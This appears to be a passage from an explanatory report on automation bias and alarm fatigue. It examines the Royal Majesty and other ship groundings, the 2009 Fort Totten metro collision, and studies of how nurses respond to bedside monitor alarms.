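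| Check | Where its information came from | Could it reveal the drift? |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly plot on the chart | GPS receiver | No |
| Map on the radar screen | GPS receiver | No |
| Off-track alarm | GPS receiver and planned route | No |
| Position alarm | GPS receiver and autopilot, sharing a gyrocompass and speed log | No |
| Loran-C | Radio stations on land | Yes |
| Depth sounder | Seabed | Yes, over the shoals |
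| Radar echoes and lookouts | Coast, buoys, lights and water | Yes, near land |

The first four checks would have felt like four separate assurances to an officer on the bridge. Company instructions did not help him distinguish between them, because they required a position check at least every 30 minutes but did not specify how to make it.

A printer against the rear wall of the bridge also logged course and speed from the GPS data. From 13:12 on the first day, it printed courses that alternated between 197° and 0° while the ship was heading about 336°. Investigators later used the printout to establish when the cable had failed.

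### What the crew, the owner and the makers could foresee

The NTSB named four probable causes: the watch officers' overreliance on the automation, the owner's failure to train them adequately, deficiencies in the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the signs that he was off course. It described the officers as "sailing the map display". It was more cautious about their psychology, citing the 1993 flight-simulation experiments and saying the officers "may have believed" that years of reliable GPS had made a second source unnecessary. Their testimony suggested they considered GPS superior to the other instruments, but an accident report cannot measure how that belief developed.

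The officers would have found this failure hard to predict. The receiver changed its method without any visible sign at the console, and they probably did not know that the alarm they depended on could miss the failure. By the last evening, though, they did not need to understand the fault to know when to call the master. His written instructions, posted on the bridge, told them to call him immediately if they failed to sight a navigation mark by the expected time. When the second officer did not sight a buoy, he therefore had enough reason to call, whatever he believed about the GPS.

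Majesty Cruise Line, the owner, had configured the receiver to fall back to dead reckoning. STN Atlas said that it was told during construction that Loran-C would take over if GPS data were lost, and that it was not told about the fallback to dead reckoning. STN Atlas offered classroom and simulator training, but the owner did not buy it and no international rule required it. The second officer had learned the system in three weeks on board, mostly by watching it work normally.

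The clearest evidence of foresight is in the autopilot's manual, where STN Atlas warned that a navigator might lose interest in "overseeing a faultlessly functioning system" and suggested that later development might automate the supervision as well. The company had therefore anticipated complacency in general while selling equipment that depended on an attentive navigator, but it had not anticipated a GPS unit that sent dead-reckoned positions. The NTSB thought that a failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers work out what would happen if each component failed, would probably have uncovered the problem. Such analyses were already typical in aviation and aerospace.

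The NTSB's recommendations addressed both equipment and practice:

- STN Atlas should build systems that compare several independent position receivers and alert the crew to discrepancies and changes of mode.
- Raytheon should make its receivers identify the mode they are using and sound a continuous alarm until someone silences it.
- The standards bodies should add an explicit code for dead-reckoned positions.
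- Majesty Cruise Line should provide formal training, require more than one source of position, and stop running cables where people could damage them.

The NTSB also asked the US Coast Guard to seek international rules for the design, inspection and certification of integrated bridges.

### Equipment faults since 1995

Making an alarm louder does not guarantee that a crew will respond better. On 22 October 2023 the ferry Marco Polo ran aground twice off southern Sweden after a fault in its GPS receiver. According to the Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's *MARCO POLO* (2025), alarms sounded repeatedly on several systems for about ten minutes during a change of watch. The crew acknowledged them all but did nothing further. The departing officer had seen the problem before and assumed that his relief knew how to deal with it. The relief thought it affected only one radar. A second GPS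 receiver was working, and the crew could have selected it with a switch at the chart table.

The electronic chart kept plotting the ship's position by dead reckoning and showed it on its route. One radar labelled the position "Dead Reckoned", in a different colour. At 05:13 the ship struck a shoal, shook for about 20 seconds and slowed from 17 knots to 9, but the crew carried on. Eleven minutes later it ran hard aground. An hour after that, a rescue coordinator told the master that the ship appeared to be on a shoal. The master replied that the chart showed 30 metres of water. He accepted that the ship was on a shoal only after the coordinator called again and asked him to check his position on a paper chart.

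The Swedish investigators blamed poor training, reliance on a single method of navigation, and inadequate procedures for loss of GPS. SWZ Maritime's *One grounding not enough to warrant attention* (2025), which gives an anonymised account matching the case, points out that two radar distances would have shown the true position. Its editor's note suggests that reliable electronic charts may have made mariners complacent. Fatigue is another possible explanation, since the officers worked twelve-hour watches. The NTSB had ruled it out on the Royal Majesty.

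### Deliberate interference

Attackers can also deprive a ship of its position by jamming, which drowns out satellite signals, or spoofing, which replaces them with false ones. The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near Jeddah on 10 May 2025. Schuler (2025), in *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding*, reported that an analyst at the tracking company Pole Star Global blamed false signals. This is a commercial analysis, not an official investigation's finding, and Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* noted that the ship's operator had not publicly confirmed it.

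The case reveals little about automation bias so far. The evidence is mainly the ship's broadcast track, which at one point placed it some 80 km inland, according to Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025). The track does not show what the officers saw or whether they believed it. If the position on their own chart jumped about in the same way, they had a much more obvious warning than the crew of the Royal Majesty, whose false position moved smoothly along the route.

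GPS interference in the area was foreseeable in a general sense. The Maritime Executive's *MSC Containership Aground in Red Sea* (2025) quotes an industry analyst who cited official reports of interference in the preceding days. Later that month MSCIO (2025), a maritime security centre linked to the EU's naval operation in the region, advised ships in affected areas to consider traditional, non-electronic navigation.

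### An autopilot that nobody switched off

The New Zealand navy ship HMNZS Manawanui was lost without any position failure. On 5 October 2024 it was surveying the seabed close to a reef in Samoa. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry* report reconstructs the last minutes from the voyage recorder. The court judged that the crew had put the ship into autopilot at about 18:13, on a heading towards land. Less than two minutes later the officer of the watch tried to turn to starboard, but the ship did not respond. He ordered more power and then full astern, but the thrusters continued to push the ship ahead. It hit the reef at 18:17:59, at more than 10 knots. Someone disengaged the autopilot about ten minutes later, and the recorder picked up the words "it was in auto and I didn't realise". Everyone aboard got off safely, and the ship sank the next day.

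This was mode confusion, in which people mistake the mode a machine is in. It was hardly automation bias, since the officers were not trusting the autopilot. They had forgotten it and thought the propulsion had failed. The crew had selected the mode themselves minutes earlier, whereas the Royal Majesty's receiver changed mode by itself. They could have fixed the problem without diagnosing it correctly, because the first step in the drill for a thruster failure was to take the ship out of autopilot, but nobody did so.

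The court found that human error was the direct cause and identified twelve contributing factors, many of them within the navy's control. Neither the commanding officer nor the officer supervising the watch held the required endorsement for that ship, and the supervisor had not completed all the thruster training. The court also found no evidence that the navy had ever approved the ship for survey work. The navy could have discovered each of these gaps before the ship left port.

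## A metro system that lost a train: Fort Totten, 2009

On the afternoon of 22 June 2009, a train on the Red Line of the Washington, D.C. metro ran into the back of a stationary train near Fort Totten station at about 49 mph. The collision killed nine people, including the operator of the moving train, and emergency crews took 52 others to hospital. The metro's automatic train control had stopped detecting the stationary train. Unlike the position alarm on the Royal Majesty, which never sounded, the control room's computer in Washington had been issuing alarms about the faulty section of track for five days, among thousands of others, and deleting them automatically. Most of what follows comes from the NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010).

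### How a track circuit detects a train

The Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA) divides its metro tracks into about 3,000 electrically separate sections called track circuits. A transmitter at one end of each section sends a coded signal through the rails to a receiver at the other end. The arriving signal keeps a relay (a switch worked by an electromagnet) raised, which indicates that the section is vacant. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the signal before it reaches the receiver. The relay then drops, which indicates that the section is occupied.

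Engineers designed this arrangement to be fail-safe. A broken wire or dead transmitter also makes the relay drop, so the system reports a train that isn't there and holds other trains back. The dangerous error is for the relay to stay up while a train is on the section, which can happen only if the receiver picks up a signal like the transmitter's from somewhere other than the rails.

At Fort Totten, the transmitter for circuit B2-304 produced parasitic oscillation, an unwanted signal that an amplifier generates by itself. The oscillation came in bursts that kept time with the coded signal, because it occurred only while the transmitter was sending. The bursts travelled through the metal equipment rack to the receiver, which responded as if the real signal had arrived. The fault depended erratically on the transmitter's power. In later tests, the circuit failed to detect trains at 55% power,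 the setting on the day of the accident, but detected them at 30% and 60%.

### How the fault stopped one train and released the next

Trackside equipment sends each train a speed limit through the rails, but only on sections that register as occupied. A train that receives no command defaults to 0 mph and brakes. Trains on B2-304 therefore stopped receiving speed commands as soon as the system stopped detecting them. Most were moving fast enough to coast off the 225-metre section, and the next circuit detected them and restored their commands.

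Train 214's operator was driving manually and slowing for a train ahead, so the train entered the section at about 25 mph, below its limit of 45 mph. It was about 137 metres long and stopped entirely inside the section. The operator saw the 0 mph command and assumed the system was keeping him clear of the train in front.

Train 112, behind him, was in automatic mode, in which the control system accelerates and brakes while the operator watches. At 4:56:41 pm it received a correct command to stop, and its operator told the passengers there was a train ahead. At 4:57:20 the command changed to 55 mph, because the track in front now registered as vacant, and the train began to accelerate towards train 214.

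The NTSB thought that the operator of train 112 had probably come to trust the system, and cited the same 1993 experiments on complacency as in its Royal Majesty report. But this was hardly automation bias, because for most of the run she had no evidence that the system was wrong. A curve and a fence hid the other train. In a reconstruction, part of its rear came into view at about 360 metres and all of it at 143 metres. If she had braked as soon as she could see the whole rear, the trains would still have collided at about 24 mph. If she had braked three seconds later, they would have collided at 44 mph.

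These figures imply a stopping distance of very roughly 180 metres, so she might have stopped in time if she had braked at the first partial glimpse. But she would have had only seconds to recognise that the half-hidden train was stationary and that her own train was not going to brake by itself. She had every reason to think the train ahead was moving away. Investigators found the emergency brake button pressed.

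WMATA required automatic mode, but the operator of train 214 drove by hand because he did not trust the automation to stop with every door inside the station. In Lee and See's terms, his trust had some functional specificity, since he distrusted the automation's station stops but trusted its train separation, which was failing. Driving by hand contributed to his low speed, but the circuit was failing to detect trains in either mode, and congestion could have slowed an automatic train there too.

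### Five days with an open work order

WMATA was replacing ageing signal equipment. On the night of 16 June, a crew replaced one of the devices that connect B2-304 to the rails and had to raise the transmitter's power from 30% to 55% to make the circuit work. The new setting was within the design limits, but it made the spurious signal strong enough to keep the relay energised. From the morning of 17 June until the collision, the circuit detected almost no trains.

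The crew instead noticed that the circuit was "bobbing", or flickering between vacant and occupied with no train nearby. They replaced a circuit card, but the bobbing continued. The crew leader phoned her supervisor, who told the crew to stay until they had watched two trains go through. The crew leader later said that the circuit had detected the first train properly and that they had noticed no problem with the second, but the recorded data show that the circuit missed the first. Shortly before 6:00 am she reported the bobbing to the maintenance desk in the control centre, and the crew went off duty.

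The desk opened a work order at 6:50 am, and nobody acted on it in the five days before the accident. Managers reviewed lists of "incident tickets", which staff created for unusual events in train operation. This work order had no ticket, so it was not on the lists. WMATA completed 48 other maintenance orders in those five days, mostly for faults that prevented controllers from setting routes.

A second crew arrived for a routine inspection later that day or the next day (the NTSB gives both dates). They laid a shunt, a conductor that imitates a train's axle, across the rails three metres from the transmitter end. The relay dropped, so the circuit passed. But the circuit still worked reliably only at that spot. When investigators later put a shunt in the middle of the section, the circuit did not detect it.

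The second crew also saw the bobbing. They compared voltages with past records, found nothing unusual and wrote the problem in the logbook. They did not report it to the maintenance desk, because it seemed to have cleared and the circuit had passed its test. They did not know about the open work order and assumed that the first crew would return.

This circuit had been bobbing, showing trains that weren't there, since December 2007. An earlier work order had stayed open for nearly seven months before somebody closed it without recording a repair. Staff had good reason to regard bobbing as a nuisance, because a false train causes delay but no collision. In June 2009, however, the bobbing accompanied a dangerous fault. The first crew's supervisor told investigators that technicians should shut down a doubtful circuit and deal with the consequences later, but that "the mentality now is move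 trains".

Train operators also had a clue, because nearly all of them briefly lost their speed commands on B2-304. The NTSB found no record that any reported it. Such losses were common in normal operation, and a train ahead usually explained them, much as "chopping" explained the small letters on the Royal Majesty's receiver.

### Eight thousand alarms a week

Trackside equipment kept the trains apart, and the controllers downtown could not change the speed commands it sent. The controllers set routes, managed delays and handled emergencies, using screens that showed each track circuit as a small rectangle, grey for vacant and red for occupied.

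Their software looked for implausible patterns and raised two kinds of track-circuit alarm. A "failed occupied" alarm meant a circuit was reporting a train where none could be, and there were about 5,000 of these a week. A "failed vacant" alarm meant a circuit was reporting no train where there should have been one, and there were about 3,000 a week. Together they averaged one every 76 seconds, divided among three consoles. At that rate, the system would have produced about 5,700 alarms between when the part was replaced and the collision.

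A "failed vacant" alarm could signal the dangerous error, but a bobbing circuit set off a cascade of both kinds of alarm. Many of them correctly reported faulty equipment, but most presumably did not mean that the system had lost a train, and the message gave a controller little help in telling which ones did.

WMATA classed both kinds of alarm as "minor" because there were so many of them. A major alarm stayed on the screen until a controller acknowledged it and somebody deleted it by hand. The computer acknowledged and deleted a minor alarm if nobody had done so within 60 seconds. WMATA later defended the classification in court, arguing that treating the alarms as major would divert staff from other "critical responsibilities", according to Courthouse News' *Judge Pares Claims from D.C. Metro Crash Lawsuit*.

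A coloured symbol stayed on the circuit after the message had gone, but only while the software still classed the circuit as faulty. If the circuit went back to normal, so did the symbol, even if nobody had looked at it.

Bobbing circuits also created "ghost trains", which appeared on the screen but did not exist. The software deleted more than 1,000 of them a week. If every circuit under a displayed train read vacant for 30 seconds, it removed the train without raising an alarm. On 22 June it applied this rule to train 214, as the reconstructed screens show:

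| Time (pm) | On the controllers' screen | On the track |
|---|---|---|
| 4:57:02 | Train 214 on B2-312 and B2-304 | Train 214 about to enter B2-304 |
| 4:57:19 | Train 214 on B2-312 only; B2-304 vacant and normal | Train 214 stopped inside B2-304 |
| 4:57:39 | Train 214 gone; train 112 shown on B2-312 | Train 214 still stopped; train 112 three sections back and accelerating |
| 4:58:10 | Train 112 on B2-312; power lost ahead | Both trains in B2-304 after the collision |

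The software thus removed a real train about half a minute before the collision. The reconstructed screens show circuit B2-304 working normally while train 214 stood on it, and the symbol for a faulty circuit on its neighbours.

### Human habituation and automatic acknowledgement

The NTSB wrote that so many alarms "would have thoroughly desensitized" the controllers. This is plausible, but the report contains no measurements of how they responded. Such measurements would be hard to interpret because, under the 60-second rule, an alarm that a controller read and dismissed ended in the same way as one that nobody noticed. They would not distinguish alarm habituation from the cry-wolf effect, or either of these from controllers simply accepting that the alarms were "minor".

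Whether controllers had become habituated was partly irrelevant, because the software applied WMATA's rule to every alarm, from the first of a controller's career to the ten-thousandth. People habituate gradually, so a new colleague may still respond to an alarm that others ignore. The rule also prevented a backlog of unanswered alarms, which might have led a manager to ask why there were so many. WMATA chose the classification rather than drifting into it, though the tolerance behind it may have grown more gradually. The NTSB suggests that managers tolerated malfunctions partly because of how the system had performed in the past, which is also how operators learn to stop checking a dial.

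WMATA had a point about the workload. If controllers had needed to clear 8,000 alarms a week by hand, they might well have done it as automatically as the computer did, like the software testers who approved a dangerous command after dozens of harmless ones. But WMATA had other options that were outside the controllers' power. It could have removed more than half the alarms by repairing about 100 of the 3,000 circuits. It could also have used a better filter, already written by its engineers, to pick out lost trains.

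The NTSB concluded that nobody could reasonably have expected the controllers to know that a collision was coming or to alert either train, given the design of the information system and the number of alarms. The displays were not meant to warn of collisions, and they became inaccurate wherever the track circuits were faulty. Even a controller who suspected a collision was coming would have had under 50 seconds between train 112's new speed command and the impact.

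That reasoning is strong for the last minute but less obviously so for the five days before it, when a controller watching B2-304 closely might have noticed trains repeatedly disappearing there. On this point, the NTSB found that the symbols' return to normal masked the fault, and that it was unclear what controllers were supposed to do about such an alarm. Controllers surely knew that track circuits often misbehaved, but they had no practical way to learn that this one had changed from reporting nonexistent trains to missing real ones.

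### What WMATA had known since 2005

WMATA staff had seen this kind of failure four years earlier. On 7 June 2005, trains backed up in the tunnel between Foggy Bottom and Rosslyn stations, and one stopped on a circuit that failed to detect it. The train behind, in automatic mode, kept going until its operator saw the stationary train and stopped about 15 metres short. When the trains moved up, his train stopped on the same circuit, and the operator behind him had to brake, stopping with about 6 metres to spare. Both operators intervened in time even though they were supervising automation that had always kept trains apart, so the Fort Totten collision does not show that operators in automatic mode had stopped watching the track.

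WMATA's engineers learned of the near-collisions by chance, when one of them overheard a conversation about emergency braking. They traced the problem to the circuit, kept other trains out of the area and replaced every component, but never established the cause. One engineer kept the old modules in his office. After Fort Totten, investigators tested them and found the same kind of parasitic oscillation. Archived data showed that the Rosslyn circuit had been intermittently failing to detect trains since at least October 1988, as far back as the records went.

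The first of the engineers' two safeguards was a better test. They had realised that a circuit could detect a shunt at its ends but miss a train in the middle, so a June 2005 bulletin told technicians to place a shunt in the middle as well. A second bulletin, in October 2006, required them to test with the shunt in three positions after a replacement like the one at Fort Totten.

The other safeguard was the "loss-of-shunt" tool, a program that searched the recorded data for lost trains. It looked for sections that read vacant less than three seconds after a train's front entered the next section. Even a short train needs at least three seconds to clear a section, so the circuit had probably lost a train that was still on it.

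Neither safeguard became routine. The NTSB interviewed five technicians and a supervisor who had all worked there in 2005, and none knew of the first bulletin. The supervisor knew of the second but thought it applied only to a different type of equipment. The form for recording tests had boxes for the two ends of a circuit but none for the middle. The engineers ran the loss-of-shunt tool weekly at first, then handed it to the maintenance department with advice to run it monthly. Managers said it was still in use, but WMATA could find no records of the results.

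The leader of the first crew said that she had tested B2-304 at three points and that it passed each time. The NTSB doubted that she had tested the middle of the circuit, because its own tests there consistently failed. It concluded that either crew would have found the fault if they had done the correct test. The software tool was less certain to catch it. A monthly run had only about a one-in-six chance of falling within the five days, and a weekly run about five in seven. Regular use of the tool might still have shown managers that Rosslyn was not an isolated case.

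Another warning came at Fort Totten itself in December 2007, when a logbook entry recorded that a nearby circuit, B1-245, was failing to detect a train standing on it. Technicians adjusted the circuit, temporarily took it out of service and replaced several parts, but the data show that it kept failing to detect trains until August 2009. Staff at the station had therefore seen the dangerous error, as well as the harmless flicker, 18 months before the collision.

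WMATA knew from Rosslyn that a circuit could fail to detect a stationary train and that the next train would then drive towards it, though it could not easily have predicted that B2-304 would fail on 17 June or that oscillation would be the cause. It also had a test that would have revealed the problem even if no one understood the electronics. The NTSB named the failure of the circuit modules and the failure to adopt that test throughout the system as probable causes. It listed WMATA's lack of a safety culture and weak outside oversight among the contributing factors.

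Alstom, which had taken over the original maker of the modules, had less specific knowledge. It knew of a continuous form of parasitic oscillation but considered it harmless, and its maintenance instructions included no test that would have found the pulsed form. In 2004 it warned customers against combining its equipment with other companies' parts, and WMATA's technicians had similar worries. But the NTSB found that mixing parts did not cause the accident, because circuits made entirely of the original parts oscillated in the same way.

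In the lawsuits that followed, Judge Reggie Walton held that sovereign immunity, which shields some government decisions from lawsuits, protected WMATA's choice to class the alarms as minor, Courthouse News reported. That ruling did not depend on what WMATA could foresee. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *In the Matter of the Fort Totten Metrorail Cases* (2012), he refused to dismiss all the claims against the three equipment and software suppliers before trial, though he partly granted a separate motion by the software company, ARINC. WMATA and the suppliers eventually chose not to contest liability, according to IEEE Spectrum's *2009 DC Metro Fatal Crash*.

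### Recommendations and the return of automatic operation

Three weeks after the collision, the NTSB urged WMATA to monitor its track data in real time and generate an automatic alert whenever a circuit stopped detecting a train. WMATA said no commercial system could do this and began to develop one. In the meantime, engineers reviewed loss-of-shunt reports twice a day. They also worked on reducing the tool's false alarms, since a new alert that was usually wrong could have been ignored like the old ones. When the NTSB adopted its report in July 2010, it considered WMATA's response acceptable, but the recommendation was still open.

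WMATA also tested its circuits for parasitic oscillation. In late 2009, technicians checked 1,482 of them and found 82 with the type seen at Fort Totten, though by WMATA's threshold only eight needed correction. The NTSB considered the remaining risk unacceptable. Its final recommendations to WMATA included the following:

- permanently remove all modules of the generation that had failed;
- analyse every foreseeable way in which the control system could lose the separation between trains;
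- make sure that technicians receive safety bulletins, understand them and act on them;
- let employees report safety problems without punishment, and review those reports together with the recorded data.

The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (2024), the independent body that now oversees the metro's safety, audited the train control system and found some improvements since its previous audit in 2021. But it also found the metro was not carrying out some key safety commitments.

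After the collision, WMATA switched all its trains to manual operation. This gave operators more to do but did not remove the hazard, because manually driven trains depended on the same track circuits for their speed limits. Trains' *DC Metrorail gets approval to restore automated operation* notes that investigators eventually cleared the automatic operation system. That is correct if the term covers only the equipment that drives the train, because the fault was in the track circuits, which failed to detect a train.

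On 9 December 2024, the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission approved a return to automatic operation on the Red Line, according to its *ATO Operation, Train Operations, and Station Berthing* (2025). Automatic service began on 15 December, with an operator always in the cab, according to Mass Transit's *WMATA to begin first phase of automatic train operation on Red Line* (2024).

Trains soon began to overrun station platforms. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *ATO Training Inspection* (2025) counted 133 overruns on the Red Line by late January, 119 of them in automatic mode. WMATA identified two likely causes, each involving a button in the cab. One button stops automatic operation and the other cancels a station stop. WMATA issued new instructions and revised its training. By April there had been about 220 overruns on the Red Line, compared with 144 on the whole network in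 2023, according to The GW Hatchet's *Metro expands weekend hours automatic train operation* (2025). The commission advised against extending automatic operation to other lines. WMATA went ahead after early tests on the Yellow and Green lines showed 37% fewer overruns than on the Red Line, though they lasted only ten days.

Automatic operation reached the last lines in June 2025. According to WTOP's *Metro expanding full train automation to all lines for the first time*, operators still work the doors, make announcements and monitor the track. They also take over driving in bad weather, around track work and when trains in both directions share one track. These conditions are harder than usual, and Bainbridge argued that skills fade without use, so operators will probably need regular practice at driving by hand to be ready for them.

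## Patient monitors and alarm fatigue in hospitals

Researchers have measured how quickly hospital nurses respond to alarms by filming patients' rooms and noting when somebody came to look. Nobody took such measurements for Washington's rail controllers, who faced thousands of alarms. The hospital researchers were studying what clinicians call alarm fatigue, a loose term that covers alarm habituation, the cry-wolf effect and sometimes tiredness. The films show that nurses on a ward typically take about ten minutes to answer an alarm from a room with no staff in it, and that almost none of the alarms needed an answer. It is much harder to show that the useless alarms cause the delay.

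### What sets off a bedside monitor

A bedside monitor in intensive care displays several traces, including the heart's electrical activity (the ECG), breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen saturation. It calculates numbers such as heart rate from these traces and raises an alarm if a number stays above its upper limit or below its lower limit for a few seconds. A separate program checks for abnormal heart rhythms (arrhythmias). Technical alarms signal equipment problems, such as a loose electrode.

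Many unneeded alarms have ordinary causes. When a patient brushes her teeth, the electrodes shake, and the trace can look like a lethal arrhythmia. Staff often leave the hospital's default limits in place, although a heart rate that would be alarming in one patient is normal for another. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that manufacturers deliberately choose settings with low specificity, which means they accept many unneeded alarms. Since emergencies are rare, most alarms will then be unneeded, as with any sensitive detector of a rare hazard.

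*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every monitor alarm from five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, in March 2013. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients that month, and their monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 a day for each occupied bed, about one every eight minutes.

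Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 arrhythmia alarms of six audible types, using all seven available ECG traces and other measurements, and found that 88.8% were false. The false-alarm rate ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, to 97% for one kind of slow rhythm. The 88.8% figure does not apply to the other two and a half million alarms, which nobody checked.

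One patient produced 45% of the alarms that Drew and colleagues judged. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too. The patient's heartbeats were faint in six of the seven ECG traces but clear enough in the seventh, and the monitor's program missed them because it did not use every trace. In 91% of false alarms for a stopped heart, the researchers could see heartbeats in at least one trace. The manufacturer could have prevented many of these alarms without asking nurses to do anything.

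Other alarms were accurate but useless. One patient had a persistent irregular rhythm and a heart rate averaging 130 to 135, just above the default limit of 130. The monitor raised about 15,000 alarms each for the rhythm and the rate, and the patient's alarms of all kinds averaged 211 an hour for six days. The largest group of alarms in the study, about 855,000, was for premature heartbeats. Manufacturers introduced these alarms when doctors treated such beats with drugs. A trial published in 1989 found more deaths with the drugs than with a placebo, and doctors no longer act on the beats. Monitors still raise the alarms, although the San Francisco hospital had turned off their sound.

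### Timing the nurses

In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 patients at a children's hospital, half of them in intensive care and half on a general ward. Up to six small cameras covered the monitor, the patient, and every door and window through which staff could look in. When an alarm sounded with no clinician in the room, the researchers measured how long the nurse took to enter or look in. They timed only types of alarm that could signal a threat to life.

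They classed an alarm as actionable if it was correct and led to treatment or a consultation at the bedside, or should have done. The rest, which they called non-actionable, include both false alarms and nuisance alarms. Only 12.9% of the alarms about patients' condition in intensive care were actionable, and only 1.0% on the ward. For each timed alarm, the researchers counted how many non-actionable alarms the same patient had produced in the preceding two hours. They estimated typical response times with a statistical model, and also reported the observed medians:

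| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care, modelled | Intensive care, observed median | Ward, modelled | Ward, observed median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 min | 1.6 min | 7.7 min | 9.8 min |
| 30–79 | 5.3 min | 6.3 min | 11.5 min | 11.6 min |
| 80 or more | 8.5 min | 16.0 min | 15.6 min | 8.3 min |

The modelled times rose steadily in both places, though the difference between the upper two groups was not statistically significant in either. On the ward, the observed median was slightly shorter after 80 or more needless alarms than after fewer than 30, but the time by which nurses had answered three-quarters of the alarms rose from about 18 minutes to about 58. Nurses who had simply grown used to the sound would be expected to slow down on all alarms, so this looks more like nurses answering some alarms as fast as ever and leaving others for an hour. However,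 the group exposed to 80 or more needless alarms contains only 58 alarms, so the pattern may reflect a few unusual patients.

Bonafide and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the children were. They also counted alarms by patient, and a ward nurse usually had two to four patients, so the count is a poor measure of how much noise she had heard. It may be a better measure of what she had learned about that child's monitor. She had little else to judge an alarm by, since the alarm messages on her phone gave only a room number and the word "monitor".

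### Habituation, workload or triage

Bonafide's group then filmed 100 children and 38 nurses for 551 hours on one unit of the same hospital, enough to separate several influences on response time. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) gives the main results. Only 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable, about one in 235. The median response time after adjustment was 10.4 minutes, and the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to it. Other things did:

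| Circumstance | Response time | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal arrhythmia | 1.2 min | 10.4 min for other conditions |
| Nurse has one patient | 3.5 min | 10.6 min with more than two |
| Nurse has under a year's experience | 4.4 min | 8.8 min with a year or more |
| Patient's earlier alarms had needed intervention | 5.5 min | 10.7 min if they had not |
| No family in the room | 6.3 min | 11.7 min with family present |

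Several of these differences look like triage, with nurses putting the most urgent alarms first. A parent at the bedside can call for help, so an alarm from that room is less worrying. A child who has already needed rescue that day is more likely to need it again. Healio quotes the researchers' theory that nurses use rules of thumb to judge how likely an alarm is to signal a threat to life.

Nurses had little alternative, because the monitors averaged about 21 alarms an hour for each child. A nurse with three of these patients would face about one alarm a minute. If each check took a minute, she would spend nearly four hours checking alarms to find each one that mattered.

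Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that nurses answered the actionable alarms in under a minute on average, which the hospital takes as a sign that they were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would be important. That may be right, but 50 alarms is a small number, and the definition of "actionable" may make the nurses seem better at this than they were. If a child's oxygen level dips and a nurse arrives quickly and adjusts the oxygen supply, the alarm counts as actionable because she intervened. If she arrives ten minutes later, after the level has recovered by itself, reviewers may class the same alarm as non-actionable. The first study's definition was meant to include alarms that staff should have acted on but missed, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

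Habituation could still build up over months on the job rather than over two hours, which would fit the slower responses of nurses with more than a year's experience. But experienced nurses may also respond more slowly because they are better at triage or more willing to trust their judgement. Responses also slowed slightly with each hour of a shift, which could reflect habituation, tiredness or a growing list of other tasks.

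Nurses' own accounts are no more decisive. In *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, a 2025 interview study in intensive care, one nurse described a rising personal threshold for alarms, which sounds like habituation. Another admitted silencing a familiar patient's repeated alarm without checking it, which sounds more like a decision. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a survey of 70 nurses at a German university hospital, found no significant difference in reported alarm fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. More exposure should produce more habituation, but a survey of 70 people could easily miss a modest difference.

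In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months. Staff confirmed severe alarms on the monitor after a median of 11 seconds and less severe ones after 132 seconds. Responses to severe alarms slowed by one second for every 128 extra alarms an hour, while responses to less severe ones slowed by one second for about every five. Staff seem to keep responding quickly to the alarms they consider dangerous, even when alarms are frequent. However, confirming an alarm does not show that anyone looked at the patient, and Johansson and colleagues could not tell which alarms were true.

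An experiment could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time:

| Change | Habituation predicts | Cry-wolf effect predicts | Workload predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New alarm sound, same accuracy | Faster responses for a while | Little change | No change |
| More nurses, same alarms per nurse | Little change | Little change | Faster responses |
| Fewer false alarms, same staffing | Faster responses soon | Faster responses once nurses notice | Some improvement, from fewer interruptions |

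A nurse who is triaging alarms should still answer the dangerous ones quickly after a noisy night, whereas habituation should slow her response to every alarm with the same sound. The comparison needs alarms that sound the same because monitors often give lethal arrhythmias a more insistent sound, which could itself produce a faster response. Since there are few real emergencies to study, researchers could send nurses staged critical alarms, assigned at random to quiet and noisy shifts.

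### Deaths and what hospitals could foresee

In 2010 a patient at a prestigious American medical centre died after a cardiac arrest that followed several alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Drew and colleagues recount that federal investigators found the missing memories "indicative of alarm fatigue" and concluded that it had contributed to the death. Nurses who had habituated to the alarms might well remember nothing, but so might nurses who heard them, thought them unimportant and forgot them.

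The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, issued a national alert in April 2013. It had received reports of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, 94 of them in hospitals, according to ECRI (2013), a non-profit that studies the safety of medical technology. Eighty patients died, 13 permanently lost some function, and five needed extra care or a longer stay. ECRI adds that such events are known to be underreported.

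Other counts differ widely. The press release *Joint Commission Alert Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals* (2013) cites more than 560 alarm-related deaths over four years in a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database. Becker's ASC's *Joint Commission issues alert on medical device alarm safety* gives 566 deaths over five and a half years, from January 2005 to June 2010. In *Just a Nuisance*, the monitor manufacturer Philips gives a count of 216 deaths reported to the FDA between 2005 and 2010, which it attributes to ECRI. The counts are presumably based on different definitions of an alarm-related death.

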